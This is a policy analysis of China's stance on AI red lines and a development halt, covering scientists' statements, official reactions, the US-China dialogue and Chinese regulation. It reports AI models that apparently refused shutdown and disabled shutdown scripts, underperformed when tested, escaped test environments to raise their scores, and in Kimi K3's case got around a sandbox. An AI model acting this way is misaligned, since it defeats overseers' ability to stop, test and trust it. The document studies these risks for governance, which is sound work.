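Only the drafting has made much progress. Participants at a follow-up meeting, the Athens Roundtable, identified seven areas that needed red lines, including loss of control and the use of AI to run critical infrastructure without people. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that the specific proposals had notable support but not full consensus. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), participants in later workshops run by the campaign agreed on six areas: mass manipulation, children's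 safety, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zhang's *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (2026) reports that scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere started a research project in Beijing in January on a global consensus about AI guardrails.

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the kind of agreement the campaign wanted. The closest was the American and Chinese plan for a dialogue and an incident channel, which contains no red lines on development.

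### Do the same people support red lines and a halt?

The first four IDAIS lists contain 25 people from mainland China. Only three of them, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng, are documented as having signed the pause letter or the superintelligence statement. All three were among the four mainland signatories at Ditchley Park, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped found the series. Among mainland signatories, documented support for a halt is much more common in the Ditchley Park group than among those who joined later.

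The founders also worked with leading Western advocates of a halt. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, signed the joint statements at Ditchley Park and in Shanghai. In April 2026, Xue and Zeng appeared with him at a public meeting about existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026). This is good evidence of regular contact, but it doesn't show that the founders shared Tegmark's position on a halt. The meeting's announced purpose was international cooperation.

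The other 22 may have joined because red lines required less of them than a pause would. Zhang Peng could support the Beijing list and still train Zhipu's next model, but a pause that covered frontier AI development in China would have stopped him.

### When does a red line become a halt?

A red line comes closer to a pause when companies must first prove that their systems are safe. In Venice, the scientists asked for a safety case that would convince the scientific community, but they admitted that the science needed to control such advanced systems did not yet exist. If regulators applied this standard strictly, no developer could meet it for a sufficiently advanced model, and all of them would have to stop at the threshold until the research caught up.

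That outcome would be very close to what the 2025 superintelligence statement calls for, whose first condition is broad scientific agreement that developers will build superintelligence safely. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who signed that statement, had therefore been asking for something similar since Ditchley Park. Russell made the connection explicit at the launch of the Global Call, saying that companies could comply by not building general AI until they knew how to make it safe.

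Under the same wording, a lenient regulator could set the threshold high, accept a short series of tests as proof, and never interrupt a training run. None of the statements prevents this. How close a red line comes to a halt therefore depends mostly on who writes the test and whether the regulator has the power to stop training, and the scientists settled neither question.

### Are the red lines too vague to enforce?

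Critics raised this problem as soon as the Beijing list appeared. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) suggests that AI was already crossing some of the lines or soon would, and that it would be naive to think China and Western powers were not already using AI for weapons design and cyberattacks. The scientists' later statements partly support the first point, which matters because developers have little reason to respect the next red line if crossing one has no consequences. In Shanghai the scientists described systems that already undermined their creators' control, and in London they said that some frontier models could carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks.

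The wording makes it easier to deny that a model has crossed a line. The scientists did not say how much influence is "undue" or which losses are "serious". How much a model helps with weapons design also depends on the user, since it might greatly help a student and be useless to an expert.

Chinese researchers have tried to make the red lines more precise. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in 2025 with red lines and earlier warning indicators for self-replication, strategic deception, cyberattacks and other risks, and the laboratory's researchers tested 18 advanced models against them. Zeng, Guan and colleagues propose red lines for the people and organisations behind AI as well as for the systems. Both projects weaken the objection that the lines are vague, but they do not answer the objection about enforcement, because a company or government can ignore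 a precise line too.

Enforcement between rival countries requires verification. In Venice, the scientists proposed international funds to develop independent audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted these methods to let one state check another's claims without seeing its secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that the lack of such checks is already lowering safety standards. It says that Chinese lawmakers appear to be retreating from more ambitious rules on large-scale AI for fear of falling behind, and that American lawmakers worry about falling behind China.

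It may not be necessary to detect every violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) aims to make secret violations far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take over 25 years, which would make cheating pointless.

But these methods are best at detecting large amounts of computation, whereas most of the Beijing red lines are about what a model can do. Inspectors could count every chip in a Chinese data centre and still not know whether the model inside could copy itself. They would have to test the model or trust someone who had. Testing would require China to let foreigners examine its most valuable systems, and the United States to accept Chinese inspectors in return.

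## Speeches and state media: how official China responded

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that called for slower AI development and asked the United States to hold China back. The Foreign Ministry and state newspapers criticised the essay, and these were China's most direct official responses to a call for a slowdown. Later that month, Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue with Washington about AI risks. China did not promise to slow down on either occasion, but the Foreign Ministry did not say China would refuse.

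### Two requests in one essay

Amodei's essay, which appeared on Saturday 12 September, set out a framework for pacing frontier AI so that developers would have more time to deal with the risks. According to ABC News, Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that global pacing would need China's cooperation. The next day he told an American broadcaster that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too, as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports.

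Amodei also wanted Washington to restrict China further. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) lists the measures: no sales of powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. He also asked for a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A few days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation.

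A Chinese official could accept the essay's request to slow down but reject its provisions against China, so an angry reply to the essay is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks about slowing down. The 2023 pause letter had no such provisions.

### The Foreign Ministry's answer

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on Monday 14 September, when a journalist asked about the essay at a regular press conference. He said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest.

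"Fearmongering" presumably referred to Amodei's predictions of disaster, and the other two terms to his proposals on chips. If so, Guo was criticising the reasons for a slowdown and the measures proposed alongside it. He did not say that China would keep up its pace or that it would slow down if American companies did, so his answer is best read as criticism of the essay without a reply to its main request.

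The ministry had little reason to go further, because no government had asked China to slow down. Amodei runs a private company, and US President Donald Trump had already dismissed the idea, saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers and that "whoever wins AI wins". An offer from Guo to slow down would have gone further than Washington was willing to go, while a refusal would have made China look reckless ten days before a summit with AI on the agenda. His answer is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a formal American proposal for both countries to slow down.

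Reports differ on whether the Commerce Ministry also responded to the essay. Stan writes that the ministry criticised it. According to ABC News, the ministry was responding to the distillation accusations, which it called groundless, and accused the United States of seeking to monopolise the AI industry. Both accounts could be true if the ministry spoke twice, but only the Foreign Ministry's answer is clearly a response to the essay.

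### The *Global Times* editorial

*Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, published the harshest criticism in an editorial the day before Guo spoke. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". It said Amodei's real purpose was to preserve an American monopoly on the most advanced technology and shut China out of global AI governance.

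The newspaper argued that excluding China from global innovation would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control". It accepted that people could lose control of AI, one of the main fears behind the calls for a halt, but blamed China's exclusion for raising that risk.

This argument has some merit, because two groups of developers who do not talk to each other may repeat each other's mistakes, and one may not hear about a dangerous failure in the other's laboratory. That is a reason to share safety information, but it doesn't show that development at the current speed is safe. Two countries could cooperate closely and still build systems faster than either could learn to control them. The editorial also treats Amodei's support for chip restrictions as proof of his motives, an argument that Chinese experts repeated later in the month.

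The Cold War comparison came from a *Global Times* editorial, though Stan's headline attributes it to "Beijing". An editorial carries more weight than a signed column because it states the position of a state-run paper, but it does not bind any ministry. Guo's language the next day was noticeably milder. Readers who treat the editorial as the government's reply will overestimate how firmly the government has rejected a slowdown.

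### A steering wheel or brakes?

Ten days later, China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, published a calmer view. *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) describes the appeals from Silicon Valley as a "rare display of unity" and says the real question is how to develop and govern AI effectively. The newspaper lists the piece on its *Columnists* page, so it is a signed opinion and has less authority than an editorial.

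The column came out on 23 September, the first day of Xi's state visit to the United States. An attack on an American executive would have been awkward that day, which may explain some of the difference in tone. The columnist was also discussing a joint call from the industry rather than one man's list of restrictions on China.

The columnist clearly prefers steering AI to stopping it, which means changing where the technology goes and who benefits from it while development continues. The metaphor still leaves some room for a halt, since a car with a steering wheel also needs brakes. Someone who fears loss of control would reply that AI becomes harder to steer as development speeds up, and that developers who cannot see what lies ahead should slow down first.

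### How the coverage changed after 2023

State and Party newspapers were more divided over the pause letter in 2023. *China Daily* ran a headline telling readers to "press pause" and *Wen Hui Bao* printed Zeng Yi's case for a pause, while *Global Times* quoted opponents. Propaganda officials had probably not settled on one position that spring, since the three newspapers' headlines were so different.

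| Date | Source | Kind of text | How it treated the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | *Global Times* | News report | Quoted opponents of the pause letter |
| May 2023 | *Wen Hui Bao* | Interview | Gave a signatory space to argue for a pause |
| 13 September 2026 | *Global Times* | Editorial | Criticised Amodei's call as an attempt to contain China |
| 14 September 2026 | Foreign Ministry | Answer to a journalist | Criticised the essay but did not accept or refuse a slowdown |
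| 23 September 2026 | *China Daily* | Signed column | Preferred steering AI to braking it |
| September 2026 | *Global Times* | News reports | Quoted analysts who questioned the Americans' motives |
| December 2026 | Xinhua | News report | Covered the Hong Kong forum but left out the argument about slowing down |

None of the 2026 texts in the table supports a slowdown. This may be because Chinese developers now have more to lose from a limit on frontier AI, or because Amodei combined his proposal with restrictions on China, which made it easy to reject. The table can't distinguish between these explanations because both changes had happened by the time the newspapers responded. There is some evidence for the first in one text, the *China Daily* column, which favors continuing development even though it treats the call as a question about technology.

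Xinhua's report on the Hong Kong forum did not mention the slowdown. This omission should not count as a rejection, since it may have been an editorial decision about a long event.

### Warnings that were not replies

Chinese officials also warn about AI on their own initiative. ABC News mentions a recent article in which the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". *Qiushi* published its warning about human survival two months later.

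These texts can't be counted as answers to Amodei or to the open letters. A minister who wants a better system for managing risks may have foreign spies, leaked data or political unrest in mind. Such a system could include a power to interrupt model training, but it could just as well consist of monitoring and emergency plans. The article matters here mainly because the head of an intelligence agency wrote it. Scientists and technology regulators had been discussing AI risk for years, but an intelligence chief has a different kind of influence over the leadership.

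These warnings also make it less likely that the criticism of Amodei came from indifference to the danger. Within about two months, a state newspaper wrote about loss of control, the security minister asked for a prevention system, and a Party journal discussed human survival. Official China objected to Amodei's account of the danger and to his remedy, but its own publications described parts of the same danger.

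### What Xi means by human control

The most authoritative statement came from Xi himself, when he met Trump at the White House on 24 September. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that he said the two countries compete in AI but have "even more reasons to cooperate". He wanted them to combine their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control.

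Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said that China and the United States should work together to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report has one sentence on AI, between a passage on drugs, migration and fraud and another on Taiwan.

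Human control, a power to stop and a call to stop are three different things. A company that runs a large model and is training a bigger one has human control if its staff can direct and correct the running model. It has a power to stop if somebody can switch off the model or interrupt the training run. A call to stop is a request that the company use that power now. A government can insist on human control and a power to stop and still want the bigger model finished on schedule.

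Xi's phrase refers to the first of these. It implies a power to stop AI systems, since people hardly control a machine they cannot switch off, but he did not mention stopping. The phrase therefore falls just short of the fourth step on the foothold scale, because that step requires official language about being able to stop an AI system. The phrase has been part of Chinese diplomacy since the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, so its use in Washington and Shenzhen was not a new concession to people asking for a slowdown.

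Xi's sentence that AI must always remain under human control can also be read more strictly, to mean that nobody may build a system that people could not control, and that developers must show in advance that they could control it. That would come close to the first condition of the 2025 superintelligence statement. Chinese scientists who want a halt could use the sentence this way, which would help them because proposals in China have to fit the leadership's language. But Xi does not draw this conclusion in Xinhua's accounts of the two meetings, and an official who thinks that existing tests and rules already provide control could use the same sentence just as well.

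### The agreement in Washington

The two governments prepared for the September summit partly through their economic officials. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes candid exchanges about AI during trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those meetings to work on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The same negotiators were therefore discussing AI safety and tariffs, so either side could offer concessions on one in return for concessions on the other.

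After the visit, both governments announced the incident channel and the dialogue, whose next round is in November. Their texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical apart from one term. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue".

The American name is misleading here because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, not just the systems that the 2025 statement would ban. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but it appeared in neither the Chinese announcement nor Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the agency's first bulletin on the deal. China had agreed to talk about AI in general, but had not recognised superintelligence as a separate danger or agreed to discuss a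 ban on it.

The incident channel is the more practical result. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai and started attacking computers in California, Beijing could use the channel to say that the attack was an accident, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the same agent misbehaved in a test but never left the laboratory, nothing in the announcement suggests that Beijing would tell Washington.

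In either case the channel is used after something has gone wrong, whereas a pause is meant to prevent the accident. But rivals who wanted to pause together would also need a trusted way to report what they were doing. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The June 1963 hotline agreement did not limit either side's weapons, but the two governments signed a partial nuclear test ban less than two months later. They had been negotiating that ban for years, however, and China and the United States have not announced any talks on limiting AI development.

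CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* says that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. China presented the result more warmly. On 28 September it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The stated aim was progress in AI, which is quite different from what Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier.

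### Shenzhen and military AI

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Another ChinaTechNews article, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

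Testing before release could eventually support a red line, because both governments would need similar tests to agree that a model had crossed it. But Bessent described an exchange about testing methods, and he did not say that either government would have to keep a model off the market if it failed the tests.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The contrast helped China look like the more responsible power, and Xi gave up little, since he had not proposed a limit that Chinese companies would have to obey.

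The meeting's most specific commitment concerns weapons. On 20 November Bessent said on American television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as speaking first of "any military decisions" and then saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Unlike the first wording, the second might not cover a drone choosing a single target.

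This is an American account. Xinhua's report on the meeting includes Xi's general sentence about human control but nothing about military decisions. The Chinese side may have left the point out, or Bessent may have read a firm agreement into a general remark. Until Beijing confirms it, the agreement is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the September announcement, which both governments published. Even if confirmed, it would restrict how armed forces use AI but would not stop companies from developing more powerful models.

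In the same week, on 16 November, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Amodei had asked in September for action on such remote access. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Americans had thus adopted part of the essay that China objected to, but nothing from its section on slowing down.

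For Beijing, this made a joint slowdown harder to separate from the contest over chips. Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, had raised the problem in September. If the United States wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with import duties and a tariff truce still to settle.

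## Laws, plans and standards: can any Chinese rule halt development?

No Chinese rule published by early December 2026 appears to let an authority stop a company from training a frontier model because of what the model might be able to do. Regulators can keep a finished model from the public and order a company to suspend a service. A non-binding safety framework discusses whether people can interrupt AI systems, so the idea of a halt reaches the fourth step of the foothold scale, which is official language about stopping AI. The fifth step, a rule that can stop development, would probably need new legislation.

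### How a chatbot reaches the public

The main binding rule is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other bodies issued together. It has applied since 15 August 2023 to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company with a new model goes through roughly these steps:

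1. The company works out whether its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". If so, Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. Officials read the phrase broadly, so nearly every public chatbot qualifies.
2. It tests the model against a technical standard covering 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers have to be acceptable. From a separate set of questions that it should not answer, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent.
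3. It sends the results to the CAC's office in its province, along with details of its training data and safeguards. Officials there can try out the model themselves before they pass the file to Beijing.
4. The CAC adds the model to a public list or sends the file back. A company that builds a product on somebody else's listed model goes through a simpler local procedure.
5. After the launch, the company has to deal with illegal content and, when inspectors ask, explain its training data and algorithms.

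The procedure is formally a filing, but in practice the company waits for approval, so it works much like a licence to release. The tests mostly cover content, such as political material, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A model that could copy itself to another server would pass if it answered the questions acceptably.

### Why blocking a release is not a pause

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Alibaba's automated self-improvement run of 2026 was internal work, so the company could use the result for months before it had to file anything.

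If the CAC refuses to list a new model, the developer loses the income from it but keeps the model, can use it to write code for a successor, and can immediately start a larger training run. A pause would stop that larger run but leave the old models on sale.

Blocking a model's release keeps it away from people who would misuse it, and if the CAC often rejected dangerous models, investors might hesitate to fund the next one. Blocking release does much less to prevent loss of control, which can begin inside a laboratory. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, describes reports of models that broke out of their test environments and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores.

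Article 21 of the Interim Measures has a similar limit. It lets regulators warn a provider or order it to correct a violation, and order it to suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious, but it doesn't let them order the provider to stop training. Article 14 even lists further training of the model as a way for a provider to correct the fault when it finds illegal output.

In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). To act on this under the Interim Measures, the CAC would first have to identify a violation, and the Measures are about content, data and users' rights. If it found one, it could take Moonshot's own Kimi service offline. Moonshot could still train the next version, and the CAC could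 not recall copies that other people had downloaded.

### Could regulators use other laws?

The Interim Measures rank fairly low in Chinese law. In the *Procuratorial Daily*'s *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), the lawyer Zeng Lin classes them as departmental rules, which a court can use to judge how careful a company should have been but not as a direct basis for deciding who owns a copyright. Their rank matters even more for a halt, because China's licensing law does not let a ministry create a new kind of licence on its own. If the CAC wanted to require a permit before a large training run, the legislature or the State Council would have to create it.

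Officials can already use data rules to intervene at the training stage. In September 2025 the cyber police found that a company supplying training data had processed faces and other biometric information without assessing the effect on privacy. The *Procuratorial Daily* reports that local police penalised the company and ordered it to correct the violation. Article 7 of the Interim Measures also requires providers to train on lawfully obtained data. An official determined to stop a training run might find such a violation, but the developer could resume once it had cleaned up its data, however dangerous the model.

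It is also unclear whether Article 7 applies to a model that nobody outside the company has used. Alibaba is certainly a provider, since it runs public services, but it could argue that the exemption in Article 2 covers each unreleased model separately.

The Cybersecurity Law ranks much higher. Lawmakers amended it in October 2025, and the new version, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes an article on AI (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026). Most of this article, known as Article 20, promotes the technology. The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) lists state support for basic research, infrastructure and key technologies such as algorithms. The article also promises ethical norms and closer supervision of risks, but it creates no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The amendments raised the fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties, which gives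 regulators more leverage over careless companies, though not over training as such.

The Party decision of July 2024 has more political weight than either text. Its call for a system to oversee the *anquan* of AI could justify a power to interrupt training, since the passage is about large-scale dangers to the public. But such decisions set officials a task and leave the details to later laws and rules. More than two years later, the rules that have followed cover labelling, agents and emergency plans.

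China's leaders do not always wait for a specific rule before intervening in an industry. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 the government forced much of the private tutoring industry to become non-profit within months. The government could probably stop a training run at Alibaba just as fast if the leadership wanted to. The lack of a rule is therefore weak evidence about what the state could do in a crisis. It is better evidence about preparation, because developers have no published trigger to watch for and a foreign government considering a joint pause would have no Chinese rule to examine.

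### What the safety framework says about loss of control

Since 2024, the most explicit official writing about loss of control has come from TC260, which Sheehan and Singer call China's most influential AI standards body. It works under the CAC's guidance and has released a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September.

| Version | Date | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
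| 1.0 | September 2024 | It cannot be ruled out that future AI will obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence; a new principle calls for "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0 | September 2026 | AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency to improve itself; people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their control |

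TC260 presented its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, Version 2.0 gave more practical detail, with recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life.

The new principle in version 2.0 drew the most comment in China. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, because the aim was now to keep the technology under human control as well as to prevent particular risks (quoted in China Daily, 2025). An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival and to the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

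Version 3.0 comes closest to the worries behind the pause letter. The committee had treated self-improving AI as a future possibility in 2024, but by 2026 it described this as a tendency that had started. It also raised the question of speed, which a pause is meant to address. But it proposed a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and Version 3.0 also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

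The framework's account of misbehaving models is unusually concrete for an official Chinese text. TC260 writes that some models have reportedly refused to shut down and have altered or disabled the script meant to switch them off. It says others deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested. The committee concludes that such behaviour creates new difficulties for the "interruptibility" of AI and for the reliability of safety tests.

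The word "interruptibility" is the best evidence that the idea of a halt has reached the fourth step. Xi's phrase about human control only implies that people can stop an AI system, whereas TC260 names that ability and warns that models may be eroding it. The "circuit breakers" in version 2.0 are further evidence. But like those controls, interruptibility concerns systems that already exist.

The framework also calls for timely measures against risks to "human survival and development", which could mean halting development or only patching software. But it counts foreign export controls among the dangers to AI, because they can cut off China's supply of chips and software. A halt that the United States enforced by withholding chips would therefore count as a safety risk under the framework.

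### Does anyone have to follow the framework?

Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told China Daily that version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a benchmark for judging AI products (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). A company that ignored the framework would not break the law, though it might have more trouble with the CAC afterwards. Even a recommendation to stop training would have only this indirect effect unless a ministry wrote it into a binding rule.

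Enforcement would also depend on tests that China is still developing. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write version 3.0, describes three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, told CCTV News (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026) that regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards was still missing and urgently needed. Until regulators can test for such flaws, they are poorly placed to decide that a partly trained model has become too capable.

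Other texts have begun to turn the framework's principles into duties. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. They say developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk, which makes them a second official text about stopping AI. The Straits Times notes that outside safety assessments remain optional for developers.

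There is also a standard for responding to AI emergencies, which sets out procedures and responsibilities, but Concordia AI found that it mentions frontier risks only briefly. A company could use a response plan of this kind to contain a runaway agent, but only after something had gone wrong.

### Would an AI law create the power?

China still had no national AI law in November 2026. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission said it would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) adds that the justice minister, He Rong, had told reporters in the spring that research on AI legislation would move faster that year.

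Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. That cycle includes training, so a power to interrupt training would most likely appear in these standards and rules. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, which a regulator would need to know about before it could order anyone to stop. But Wang also spoke of transition periods to lighten the burden on companies, and of regulatory sandboxes, where they can test new products under supervision with more room for mistakes. Phoenix's report on the press conference describes these as a way to leave space for innovation.

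The agency making the promise also leads the plan to spread AI through the economy. This makes a permit requirement for training less likely than if the CAC or the Ministry of State Security were in charge, though a strict law is still possible because planners can worry about accidents too.

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a stronger rule in a 2023 model law. Companies would need a government permit to develop or offer anything on a "negative list" of high-risk AI. If officials listed frontier models and refused a company a permit, it could not lawfully begin developing them. Of the well-known drafts, this one comes closest to the fifth step of the scale. It has no legal force, and its effect would depend on what went on the list.

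More recent proposals mostly address other problems. In October 2026, four institutes at Zhejiang University released version 1.0 of their own draft. According to Caixin, it covers questions such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work, who is liable when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, and how the victim of a face-swap video can collect evidence. It also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated requirements and too many procedures before launch, whereas a training permit would add an expensive new procedure.

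Many legal scholars also want to wait before passing a comprehensive law. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) excerpts interviews with Zhi Zhenfeng, of the academy that produced the model law, and Dai Xin of Peking University. They favour starting with rules for particular sectors and think lawmakers should now concentrate on removing barriers to AI development. They would eventually move the registration and security assessment requirements into higher-level law, which would make it easier to block a release. They also mention "clear safety red lines" but do not specify any.

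Cities and provinces are also writing their own AI regulations, which the state magazine *Outlook* described in October as exploratory steps toward more forward-looking safety rules. A city seems unlikely to use such a regulation to stop a frontier developer. Hangzhou, for example, is home to Alibaba and DeepSeek and would lose jobs and tax revenue to its neighbours if it did.

The *Procuratorial Daily* article shows how far this debate is from calling for a halt. It opens with OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to slow the scaling of its models because the risks had grown, and says the whole world is re-examining how to govern AI. It then turns to training data, the labelling of AI-generated content and legal liability. The scholars it cites agree that no single law can cover everything at once.

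On 6 November 2026 the legislature ratified the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Framework 3.0 presents the organisation as a place for countries to align their strategies, rules and technical standards. Governments could one day negotiate a red line there, but nothing announced so far gives the organisation authority over developers.

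### The plans that promote AI

The Politburo, the Party's main leadership body, issued instructions on general AI in April 2023, a month after the pause letter. It told officials to attach importance to developing the technology, create a good environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. Officials who wanted to regulate could cite the last clause, but putting development first would have made it hard for any of them to propose a six-month halt.

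The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for the use of intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets could be compatible with a halt, because the plan is mainly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, and they could do much of that with existing models. A pause on training larger models would slow the plan less than a ban on new services, but the power Chinese regulators have is to ban services.

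The 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan mentions a form of regulation that could be adapted to halt development. Under the plan, as Phoenix reports it, officials are to explore sandboxes and "trigger-based" supervision. In Chinese regulatory practice, "trigger-based" usually means that officials leave a new business alone until it crosses a set line, and then step in. If that line were a dangerous capability found during training, the rule would closely resemble the early-warning thresholds that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Venice in 2024. But the plan, as quoted, presents both methods as ways to tolerate mistakes within controllable limits, so the aim was probably lighter supervision.

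### What Chinese companies have promised

The strongest promise to stop development came from a company, Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined 15 other developers in making voluntary commitments. They agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. On its face, this is a conditional promise to halt development.

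The promise depends on published thresholds, since otherwise nobody can tell when a company ought to stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such published policies, none from mainland China. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute identifies policies for five American and British laboratories but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Both were compiled before the newest Chinese models came out, and a Chinese company may have published thresholds since. Z.ai has shown some restraint over release. In September 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* highlighted the staged release of Z.ai's model GLM-5.3.

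Many more Chinese companies have signed a milder text. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised through an industry alliance to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data, be more open about their systems and support research on frontier safety. These commitments do not require a company to stop any of its work. The think tank CAICT is central to them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT also works on national standards, so it could help make the voluntary promises compulsory if the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which it serves, wanted that.

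The most detailed Chinese rule for halting work comes from the risk framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. It divides models into three zones:

- Green: the developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the model has crossed an early-warning line. The developer has to strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model.
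- Red: the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as intolerable. The developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

The laboratory's own tests in 2025 put recent frontier models in the green and yellow zones and none in the red, so the rule has not yet required anyone to stop. The rule is still better evidence for the third step of the foothold scale, expert advice that includes halting, than the *Science* paper that four Chinese scholars co-wrote. That paper addressed governments in general, whereas a state-backed Chinese laboratory helped write the rule as an instruction to developers and tied suspension to specific test results.

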